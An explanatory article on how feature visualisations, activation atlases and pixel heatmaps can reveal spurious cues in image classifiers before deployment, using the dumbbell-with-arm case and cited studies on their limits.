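# Using visualisations to detect training mishaps in image classifiers before deployment

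## What a training mishap is and why an ordinary test can hide it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "dumbbell", "hummingbird" or "fireboat". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the link between pictures and labels from examples. Sometimes a network trains without any error but still comes to rely on something its makers did not intend. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) called such cases training mishaps in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog.

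Mordvintsev and two colleagues gave the dumbbell as their example. They generated images for single classes by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network gave the result a high score for the class. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They did not report checking the training photographs or trying the network on a dumbbell lying on the floor. The images therefore support the modest conclusion that arms raise the dumbbell score. They don't show whether the network would miss a dumbbell with no arm near it, which is probably what a user of the classifier cares about.

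The post drew a general lesson from the case: "Visualization can help us correct these kinds of training mishaps." This implies that a person who looks at such images will notice the fault, and that noticing it leads to a repair. The dumbbell case supports the first point for a single class, but the post describes no repair.

Later work suggests that the dumbbell problem extends beyond one old network. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) examines ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs widely used to train classifiers. "Dumbbell" is among 100 classes for which the paper presents photographs that do not show the object, but that at least two of four classifiers labelled as the object anyway. *SpurLens* (2025) includes dumbbells in a trial of five multimodal models, which take in text as well as images. Each model's accuracy on dumbbells changed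 by 6 to 13 percentage points depending on whether a particular other item was present. The item was a yoga block for two of the models, and a kettlebell, a fitness tracker and floor tiles for one each of the others.

### How a classifier learns

A network of the kind in the 2015 post has 10 to 30 layers, each working on the output of the one before. A layer consists of units, and each unit responds to an input with a number called its activation. Units in the first layers tend to respond to edges and corners, those in the middle layers to shapes and parts, such as a door or a leaf, and those in the last layers to whole buildings or trees. The visual patterns that units detect are called the network's features.

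The last layer before the class scores, the penultimate layer, matters most for what follows. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, it has 2,048 units. To score a class, the network multiplies each of these activations by a weight specific to that class and adds up the results:

logit = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈ + b

Here a₁ is the activation of the first unit, w₁ is the weight that connects it to the class, and b is a constant. The sum is the class's logit, or raw score. A final step turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer.

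Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and engineers then run the network on labelled photographs, about 1,300 per class in ImageNet. For each photograph a formula called the loss gives a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. Training consists of changing the weights, here and in all the earlier layers, in small steps that bring the average loss down. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, write the goal in one line:

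arg min over θ of Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

This means finding the settings θ that minimise the sum of the losses ℓ over all images xᵢ and their labels yᵢ.

Suppose a unit in the penultimate layer responds to bare forearms with activation a, and the network currently gives "dumbbell" a probability of p. Under the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, a photograph of a dumbbell raises the weight between this unit and the dumbbell logit by an amount proportional to (1 − p) × a. A photograph of anything else lowers it by an amount proportional to p × a. If forearms appear in nearly every dumbbell photograph and seldom elsewhere, the increases exceed the decreases and the weight grows. A unit that responds to the metal bar gains weight by the same rule, which does not distinguish the object from the arm that appears with it.

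Once the arm alone brings p close to 1, the factor (1 − p) is close to zero. This factor scales the change to every weight on that photograph, so the weight on the bar barely changes either. A cue that the network learns early can therefore leave the real object only partly learned.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) states that models exploit a predictive cue whether or not it fits the intended task, because the objective is only to minimise error. When several cues would work, networks tend to learn the ones that are easiest to fit, such as a background texture, a colour cast or a watermark. This tendency is called simplicity bias. It may not explain the dumbbell, since an arm is not obviously simpler than a bar with a weight at each end.

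The same problem also goes by other names. Some research communities call it shortcut learning and others call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that these communities mostly cite their own members even though they share a goal.

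### Core features and spurious cues

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) distinguishes core features from spurious cues. A core feature is always part of the object's definition. A spurious cue is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it, as fingers often appear with a sticking plaster. For a dumbbell, the bar and weights are core features and an arm is a spurious cue.

Neuhaus and colleagues concede that spurious signals are difficult to define properly, and Adebayo and colleagues say that it takes domain expertise to decide whether a given signal is spurious. A hospital's tag in the corner of a hand X-ray plainly has no bearing on the patient's age, but other cases call for a specialist.

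Relying on context is also not a fault in itself, because people do it too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, though they are affected much less than a network when those surroundings are missing. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore define a spurious cue as harmful if the cue alone, with no object in the picture, is enough to produce the label.

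In the hummingbird class examined by Neuhaus and colleagues, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the training photographs, and part of one in another 15%. Classifiers learn the feeder as well as the bird, and they label a feeder "hummingbird" even when no bird is there. The ice-hockey puck is a worse case. Pucks are tiny or not visible in the photographs, while players and the edge of the rink fill the frame, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers never learned the puck itself. The 2015 images do not show whether the classifier learned the dumbbell along with something else, as with the hummingbird, or never learned the dumbbell itself, as with the puck.

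Relying on a cue can also cause harm when the object is present but the cue is missing. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes classifiers that look for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many of the positive X-rays in popular datasets were taken after treatment, when the patient already had a chest drain, which is visible in the image. A network that learns to rely on the drain does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

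### Kinds of cue

Some spurious cues are easy to see, such as an arm, a chest drain or the ink that surgeons leave on skin, which *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists among the known cues in skin images. Others are invisible in practice. Stojnić and colleagues studied the traces that JPEG compression, sharpening and the camera itself leave in the pixels. These traces can predict a label because people photograph different things in different ways. In one large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A blurred background falls in between, because it doesn't stand out but a person who has been told about it can see it. Adebayo and colleagues count it as a non-visible cue.

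Cues also differ in how much of the image they cover. A hospital tag occupies one corner, and a drain occupies one strip of the chest. Grass behind a cow covers much of the frame, and compression traces cover all of it. A method that highlights a region can show where a drain is, but it works poorly when every part of the picture carries the signal. Cues connected with a patient's sex or race can also be spread out, and Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that such cues can be hard to tie to any consistent part of the image.

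Whether anyone suspects the cue beforehand depends on the inspector, not the picture. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. If someone had warned her about tags, she could collect X-rays with tags and check. Without the warning, she has to notice the problem among everything else the network might be using. Boland and colleagues think this lack of warning is normal in medicine, where there are many possible cues and hospitals record image details inconsistently.

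The 2015 post is appealing largely because it describes the arms in its dumbbell images as a discovery, and a method that reveals cues nobody had thought to list would be very useful. But an arm is visible, familiar and confined to one part of the picture, so the dumbbell is about as easy a case as an inspector could hope for. Finding the arms is therefore only weak evidence that the method would also reveal cues such as blur or compression.

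### Why the score stays high

Engineers usually check a classifier with a held-out test. They split their labelled photographs at random, train the network on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. This test is good at catching a network that has merely memorised its training photographs, but poor at catching one that relies on a spurious cue, because a random split puts the cue in both parts. If arms appear with dumbbells in the training photographs, they appear with them about as often in the test photographs. Delzer and Bender make the same point about test data in general, and add that the resulting score overstates how well the network will do elsewhere.

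Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. New pictures from the same source fit all three rules, so nobody can work out from the network's score on them which rule it follows. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, which showed that the network had gone by position.

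Stojnić and colleagues produced a similar split using ImageNet photographs and a cue that people can't see. They recompressed the training photographs so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, and varied the strength of that tendency. As it grew stronger, accuracy rose on test photographs compressed by the same scheme. Accuracy on the original test photographs held up while the tendency was weak, but dropped once it was strong.

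Some invented figures show how this would look for the dumbbell. Suppose that a test contains 1,000 photographs of dumbbells and that 950 of them show an arm. The classifier gets 98% of those right, which is 931 photographs. Of the 50 without an arm it gets only 20% right, which is 10. Accuracy on the class is then

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.941

or 94.1%. A team that reads this number cannot tell the classifier from one that misses 5.9% of dumbbells regardless of who is holding them. If the team cured the fault completely, so that the classifier got 98% of the armless photographs right too, the class score would rise by 3.9 points. In a test with 1,000 equally large classes, overall accuracy would rise by about 0.004 of a point.

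If the same classifier is used in an online shop where nine in ten dumbbell photographs show the dumbbell on a rack with nobody near it, its accuracy on dumbbells becomes 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 27.8%, solely because the mix of photographs has changed.

Of the 59 errors in the test, 40 are photographs without an arm, so someone who went through the errors by hand might well spot the pattern. The chance of spotting it falls quickly with fewer photographs. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 per class, and at the same rate only two or three of them would lack an arm.

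Even then, if a bare arm is enough to make the classifier predict "dumbbell", the test will reveal the error only if it includes photographs of bare arms with a different label. Neuhaus and colleagues use the example of bird feeders and hummingbirds to argue that monitoring test performance cannot detect this kind of error, so people are likely to notice it only after deployment.

A team can respond to this risk before release in three ways. It can inspect the classifier, using generated images or maps of the pixels behind a prediction, and judge whether the features they show belong to the object. It can test the classifier on images in which the cue no longer goes with the class. Or it can change the training data, for instance by adding images of dumbbells that nobody is holding, so that the arm predicts the label less well.

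## Generating images that show what a unit or class responds to

The dumbbell images of 2015 came from a technique that researchers call activation maximisation. Unlike training, it leaves the network's weights fixed and changes the picture until the network responds to it strongly. The result is called a feature visualisation, and making one takes six steps:

1. Choose a target, which can be any number the network computes, such as a class's logit, the activation of one unit, or a weighted combination of several units (a "direction").
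2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and record the target's value.
4. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the target would rise if that value rose slightly.
5. Change all the colour values a little in the direction that raises the target.
6. Repeat from step 3, usually for some hundreds or thousands of rounds.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives steps 4 and 5 as a single update:

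x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the target's value and η is the step size. Gradient ascent usually ends at a local maximum rather than the global one, so starting from different noise can produce a different image.

### Why the climb ends in noise

In this plain form the procedure fails, because it produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds very strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, calls such images "rubbish" examples.

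Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If changing any one of them by a single brightness level could raise a logit by 0.001 (an invented figure), changing all of them, each in the direction that raises the logit, would raise it by about 150, and hardly anyone would notice the difference in the picture. This increase doesn't depend on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, as they do in photographs.

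In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point to another cause of the noise. Many networks contain layers that move across the image in jumps or merge neighbouring values, and these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The researchers don't fully understand the noise, but they think it is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier go wrong. The noise therefore reflects something real about the network, but it doesn't help an inspector see how the network handles photographs.

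The usual answer is to constrain the image. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general form as

x* = arg max over x of L(x) − λR(x)

where L is the target, R is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty in *SALVE* (2025), for instance, combines the squared pixel values with the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Noise has a high total variation. Unfortunately so do sharp edges, and the penalty suppresses both.

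**Random transformations.** Before each step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts, so the image must raise the target on average over many such changes. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves by a few pixels, but a wheel or an ear still raises the target. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

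**Fourier parameterisation** treats an image as a sum of waves, in which broad waves carry the large areas of light and shade and fine waves carry edges and grain. The program adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that the fine ones no longer dominate the optimisation. This changes the route to a maximum of the objective, but not the maxima themselves or the set of possible images. Olah and colleagues got better images in fewer steps this way, but could not tell whether the change only speeds up the optimisation or also leads it to different maxima.

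**Fixed magnitude spectrum.** Fel and colleagues found that the remedies above break down on newer networks. They generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, and saw that the images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Their method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the program adjust only the phases:

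x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

F⁻¹ turns waves back into an image. The choice rests on experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. To see whether the images showed the class and not just a quirk of one network, Fel and colleagues gave them to six other classifiers. For images made from the network ResNetV2, those classifiers named the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for images made with the Fourier method alone.

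Fel and colleagues warn that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to show a spurious feature, so their method may miss some training mishaps. Sharpening, for example, mainly changes the strength of the fine waves. A method that fixes those strengths in advance probably can't show that a network relies on sharpening, and the same may hold for some compression traces. The network also responds less strongly to the images that people can read. When Fel and colleagues tested one network, the images had an average logit of 5.1 with the full method and 11.7 without the random crops, added noise and transparency mask.

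**Adversarially trained models.** Engineers can also change the classifier itself by training it on images altered to cause errors. This makes it much less sensitive to tiny pixel changes, and Fel and colleagues note that the noise patterns then appear less often. But the training may also change which features the classifier learns. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) generated images that an adversarially trained network classified with high confidence and an ordinary network of the same design did not. The images kept the shapes of the objects but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, which suggests that the adversarially trained network relied more on shape and less on texture. A team that inspects such a network in place of the one it plans to release therefore can't assume that both have learned the same features.

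### Class scores, inner units and sets of images

The class score is the obvious quantity to maximise when checking whether a class depends on the wrong thing. Olah and colleagues prefer to maximise the logit rather than the probability because it gave them better images. They are not certain why, but one possible reason is that the program can also raise the probability of "dumbbell" by lowering the logits of other classes, which may produce an image that is unlike those classes without looking like a dumbbell.

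An image made to raise a class's logit mixes together the features that raise it. The strongest features tend to fill the picture, and weaker ones may not appear at all. An image made for a single inner unit shows a narrower set of features. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) made an image for each of the three units in the last hidden layer that mattered most to a class. For "pineapple", the units appeared to detect groups of fruit, which many of the training photographs show. An image of the class alone might have shown several pineapples without making clear that the network had a detector for piles of fruit in general.

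Choosing which inner units to visualise is difficult. The penultimate layer alone can have thousands, and an inspector can't relate a unit's image to a class without also looking up the weight between them. A unit can also respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to both car bodies and the faces of cats and foxes. An inspector can visualise directions instead, but these researchers could interpret random directions less often than single units. *SALVE* takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time.

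Even for a single unit, one image can mislead. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images at once and added a term that penalised them for being alike:

maximise Σ L(xᵢ) − λ Σ S(xᵢ, xⱼ)

S measures the similarity of two images by comparing which features tend to occur together in each. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers concluded that the unit responded mostly to fur. Real photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this conclusion, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Because the extra term pushes the images to differ, it sometimes adds irrelevant details, such as eyes. Still, a varied set would have made the dumbbell case more informative, because an armless dumbbell with an equally high logit would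 have shown that the classifier did not need the arm.

Olah and colleagues argue that optimising an image, unlike collecting the photographs that activate a unit most, separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If every dumbbell photograph contains an arm, the photographs can't show which of the two a unit responds to. A program that starts from noise should draw an arm only if arm-like patterns raise the unit's activation. This argument holds only while the constraint on the image is weak. A constraint learned from photographs can bring the arm back, because arms and dumbbells appear together in them.

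### Images from a generator

The strongest constraint comes from an image generator, a network trained on a large collection of pictures to produce new ones. The program no longer adjusts pixels. It adjusts the generator's input z, and the generator G turns that into a picture:

z* = arg max over z of L(G(z))

Every candidate then looks more or less like a photograph. Augustin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They adjusted both its starting noise and the numerical encoding of the text to generate images that raised or lowered the activation of a unit that earlier researchers had labelled as spurious for the class "fiddler crab". The images linked the unit to sand.

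Augustin and colleagues also generated pictures on which an ordinary ImageNet classifier disagreed with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". They then looked for real photographs of the same kinds of scene in a large web collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes on those, which is much stronger evidence than the generated pictures alone.

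Later methods search over text prompts. *Diffexplainer* (2024) adjusts the numbers that encode a prompt, but those numbers need not correspond to any readable text. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prompt readable. A language model fills the blanks in a fixed sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier scores the image. The gradient then runs back through the whole chain to change how the language model fills the blanks. Another model describes the images in a written report. The procedure needs no training photographs. When Carnemolla and colleagues applied it to the five most active units for "dog sled" in one network, none turned out to represent a sled.

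They also measured how often the pictures activated their target, using 100 pictures for each of 30 classes. For the 15 classes with core features, an average of 86 pictures succeeded when the prompt was just the class name, and 88 when the prompt was optimised. For the 15 classes with spurious features, optimising the prompt raised the average from 43 to 63. The method therefore helped more with spurious features, where an inspector most needs it, but results varied so much between classes that the size of the gain is uncertain. Optimising a prompt takes about ten minutes per class, so covering all of ImageNet's classes would take one machine roughly a week.

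*UNBOX* (2026) refines its prompts using only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also suits a buyer who can't look inside the network. Its images for "daisy" suggested that the classifier relied on background vegetation rather than the shape of the flower.

The main objection to generators is that it is hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which come from the generator. Olah and colleagues, Fel and colleagues, and Görgün and colleagues all raise it. A generator trained on photographs of people lifting weights will tend to draw an arm with a dumbbell, whichever classifier is being inspected. Carnemolla and colleagues report that their method still recovered the right features when they started it from a misleading word, such as "lion" for a tiger. This suggests that the method can tolerate a bad starting word, but it doesn't address the generator's own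 biases.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to testing the objection. It replaced a generator trained on ImageNet with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, and the quality of the explanations dropped noticeably. The paper concludes that readers should understand such explanations relative to the generator behind them. For one feature, it also compared 2,000 pictures made under the network's guidance with 2,000 that the same generator made without that guidance. An inspector could use the same control by generating pictures of dumbbells without the classifier and counting how many include arms. If arms are as common in those pictures as in the guided ones, their presence in the guided ones is no evidence of a fault.

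### Activation atlases

Someone who makes images for one unit or class at a time has to decide where to look. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, tried to give an overview of a whole layer at once. They worked with InceptionV1, a network that won an ImageNet competition in 2014, and built each atlas as follows:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through the network and record the activations of a chosen layer at one random position in each photograph. This gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers.
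2. Reduce each list to two numbers with an algorithm that keeps similar lists close together, so that all of them fit on a flat map.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists that fall in each cell.
4. Generate an image for each cell, using as the target the direction of the cell's average.
5. Estimate which classes the average supports, by multiplying its activations by the gradient of each class's logit.

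In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads shade into fur, then into legs standing on ground, then into bare ground, beaches and open water. The atlas also has a large region of people, although few ImageNet classes are about them. The cells in that region support classes such as "hammer" and "flute", objects that people hold in photographs.

To look for faults, Carter and colleagues kept only the activations that matter to two similar classes and arranged them by which of the two they favour. Three comparisons produced something odd:

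- Between "frying pan" and "wok", images resembling noodles lay on the wok side.
- Between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a round, shiny, metallic shape lay on the scuba side. Its strongest link was to "steam locomotive", and the researchers think the network uses its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks.
- Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one detector on the shark side appeared to serve for both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

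The noodle and baseball faults are of different kinds. Noodles are an ordinary spurious cue, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed more noodles in woks than in frying pans. The baseball fault arises because the network has one detector for two things that look alike. Baseballs do not appear in photographs of sharks, so searching those photographs for an unwanted companion object would not reveal the fault. It is easy to think of counterexample images for the first fault, such as woks without noodles, but less clear which photographs would make the network learn separate detectors for the second.

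Carter and colleagues then tested their interpretation by pasting small pictures into photographs. A small baseball in the corner of a grey whale photograph changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan had less effect. In hindsight, the researchers attributed this to the noodle images being nearer the middle of the comparison map.

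The researchers then tried sets of ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches moved about 2 in 5 photographs to the intended class. When the researchers chose the most effective corner and patch size for each photograph, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to make sure it did not work merely by covering the original object.

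This is better evidence than most feature visualisations come with, because people predicted an error from the images and then produced it. However, Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they report that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch and that some images in an atlas have no effect when pasted in. They expect that a systematic search would find patches more reliably, and they note that patches optimised by computer are far more effective than theirs. The 2 in 5 success rate is for patches people chose because they looked promising, not the share of odd-looking images in an atlas that turn out to be real faults. The atlas's advantage was that it suggested the patches before anyone knew to look for them.

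An atlas contains only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it can't show how the network would treat something missing from them. Averaging within a cell can hide a feature, and the result depends on the grid size and the settings of the algorithm that makes the map. Atlases of slightly different networks are hard to compare, which makes it difficult to check whether retraining has removed a fault.

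### Whether the images can be trusted

The patch test checked only a handful of images from one network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked more generally whether a network processes generated images the way it processes photographs. If a generated cat raises the "cat" logit through different units from those that respond to photographs of cats, its details may be a poor guide to what matters in a photograph.

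They used the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues to make class images for InceptionV1, then compared the activations from these images with those from photographs, layer by layer. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when two pictures activate the same units most and the same units least. They scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. A complete comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used ten random classes, ten generated images per class, and a sample of the possible pairs.

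Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the generated images scored close to 0, meaning that a generated cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, is not very worrying. They are more concerned about the middle layers, where units are supposed to detect parts of objects.

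An ordinary change of source doesn't explain why generated images do badly in this comparison. Geirhos and colleagues repeated it with two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In nearly every layer, photographs of the same kind in those sets were still much more similar to each other than generated images were to photographs of their class. The generated images may still do badly just because they are further from ImageNet than either set.

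A generated image of a dumbbell with an arm does have a high dumbbell logit, but the check undermines the inference that the network responds to photographs in the same way. The researchers therefore recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also show that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations display almost anything while barely changing its accuracy, so an outside auditor has even less reason to rely on them alone.

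#### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues add a mathematical argument that would apply even to a perfect optimiser. They treat a unit or class score as a function f from images to numbers. Feature visualisation gives the inspector the images with the highest and lowest values of f, along with those two values. They ask whether the inspector can use these to predict f(x) for a new image x.

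One safe strategy is always to guess halfway between the highest and lowest values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no strategy is guaranteed to do better. For any prediction rule D and any function f, there is another function f′ of the same general type, with exactly the same feature visualisation, for which

max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

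This holds for neural networks, including trained ones. A companion theorem shows that the inspector can't even be sure whether a new image scores closer to the top or the bottom of the range. The inspector gets a guarantee only under very strong assumptions, such as the function being a straight line with a single input.

A toy example shows why this matters for training mishaps. Suppose two classifiers score a picture by whether it contains a bar with weights (b = 1) and whether it contains an arm (m = 1):

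- sound classifier: 0.9b + 0.1m
- faulty classifier: 0.1b + 0.9m

Both classifiers give their highest score, 1, to a picture of a dumbbell with an arm, and their lowest, 0, to a picture with neither. Their feature visualisations are identical. Yet for a dumbbell lying on the floor, the correctly trained classifier gives a score of 0.9 and the faulty one gives 0.1.

The theorem proves that a misleading counterpart always exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, although they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, not contrived ones. The theorem is therefore compatible with experiments in which people use generated images to predict a unit's response better than chance. The researchers think the argument also applies to a short list of the photographs that activate a unit most, so replacing generated images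 with real ones would not avoid the problem. But the argument assumes that the inspector has no other evidence. In the toy example, a single photograph of a dumbbell on the floor is enough to tell the two classifiers apart.

#### Moving away from the maximum

Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building networks with a simpler structure or giving up maximisation. Their evidence for simpler structure is preliminary. Across 84 units, people tended to interpret a unit more successfully when the direction of the climb changed less in its first steps (a correlation of −0.36), but a second measure of simplicity showed no relation to their success.

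VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, adjusts the generated image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. This discourages patterns repeated all over the picture, because they would produce too many high activations. The resulting images are much easier to recognise. In a test with images made from ResNet-50, CLIP classified 67% of the VITAL images correctly, compared with 13% of the MACO images and 7% of those made with the Fourier method. For real photographs the figure was 69%.

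Because VITAL makes its images resemble real photographs, it can also reproduce details that don't affect the unit or class score. For inner units, Görgün and colleagues account for this by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. For example, grass may activate some channels in many photographs of birds without mattering to a unit that detects beaks. For a whole class, the reference images are random photographs of that class. If most of them contain an arm, the VITAL image will tend to contain one too, whether or not the class score depends on it, unless a similar weighting removes it.

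VITAL images would probably do well on the layer-by-layer check, since the method optimises something close to what the check measures. But an image can pass the check and still mislead an inspector. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass their check, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

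## Heatmaps that show which pixels drove a prediction

A heatmap scores how much each pixel or region of a single image contributed to the prediction, usually with the highest scores in the warmest colours. It describes how the network responded to a real photograph, so the inspector doesn't have to worry, as with generated images, about whether the network treats the image like a photograph. If a classifier labels a photograph of a weightlifter "dumbbell" and the warmest region is the arm, the inspector has reason to suspect that the arm drove the prediction, even though a dumbbell is also in the picture.

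Several methods can calculate a pixel's contribution, and they can give different results. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares heatmaps for the same prediction on a retinal scan. Some mark a narrow region low in the image, while others are more diffuse.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest heatmap is the gradient of the class's logit S with respect to the image x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Feature visualisation uses this gradient to change the picture. To make a heatmap, the program computes the gradient once and displays its size at each pixel. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot.

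A large gradient at a pixel doesn't mean that the pixel produced the logit. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give the example of a network that plays the video game Breakout. The gradient was strongest around the ball rather than on it, in places where a ball would have changed the network's output most. A gradient can also be close to zero on something important. If the bar of a dumbbell has already raised the logit as far as it can, small changes to the bar don't affect it.

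Integrated gradients, a variant that addresses this, fades the photograph in from a blank baseline x̄, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the way:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The scores then add up to the photograph's logit minus the baseline's. But a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero because of the factor (x − x̄), so a black dumbbell could be missing from a map made with a black baseline. A variant that needs less computation multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the photograph to reduce speckle, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient is passed back through the network.

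Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where each channel k still has a small grid of activations Aᵏ that corresponds roughly to positions in the photograph. It gives each channel a weight and adds the grids together:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Z is the number of cells in the grid, which is 49 in ResNet-50 for an image of the usual size. In that network, each activation in the penultimate layer is the average of one channel's grid, so αₖ is wₖ/49, where wₖ is the weight between the channel and the class. Without the step that sets negative values to zero, the map's cells add up to the logit minus its constant b, so each cell shows how much its position contributes to the logit.

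This makes Grad-CAM easy to interpret, but the map is coarse. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so a hand and the bar it grips can easily share a cell. A cell's activations also depend on pixels outside its block.

### Passing the score back and hiding parts of the image

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the class score as a quantity to divide up. It starts at the output and works back, and at each layer every unit hands its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

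Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received 20 from one unit and 10 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. At the end every pixel has a share of the relevance, and in the basic version the shares add up to the original score. Other versions treat positive and negative contributions differently, so the inspector has to choose between rules that can give different maps.

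A more direct approach is to hide part of the image and see how far the score drops. This requires only the classifier's output, but something has to fill the gap, such as a grey or black square or a blurred patch. The network may respond to the filling as well as to the loss of what was there. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, call this missingness bias and avoid it by deleting patches instead of painting over them. They can do this because vision transformers cut an image into patches, called tokens, and still work when some are missing.

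Hiding one patch at a time has another weakness, which deletion does not fix. If an arm covers ten patches and any five are enough to raise the dumbbell score, removing a single patch leaves the score almost unchanged, so all ten could look unimportant.

### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows which region of an image drove the prediction, but not which property of that region mattered. If the heatmap highlights an arm, the network may be responding to the colour of skin, the outline of a forearm or a hand closed around a bar. The right fix depends on which of these it is. For example, adding photographs of gloved hands holding other objects would do little to correct a network that responds to bare skin.

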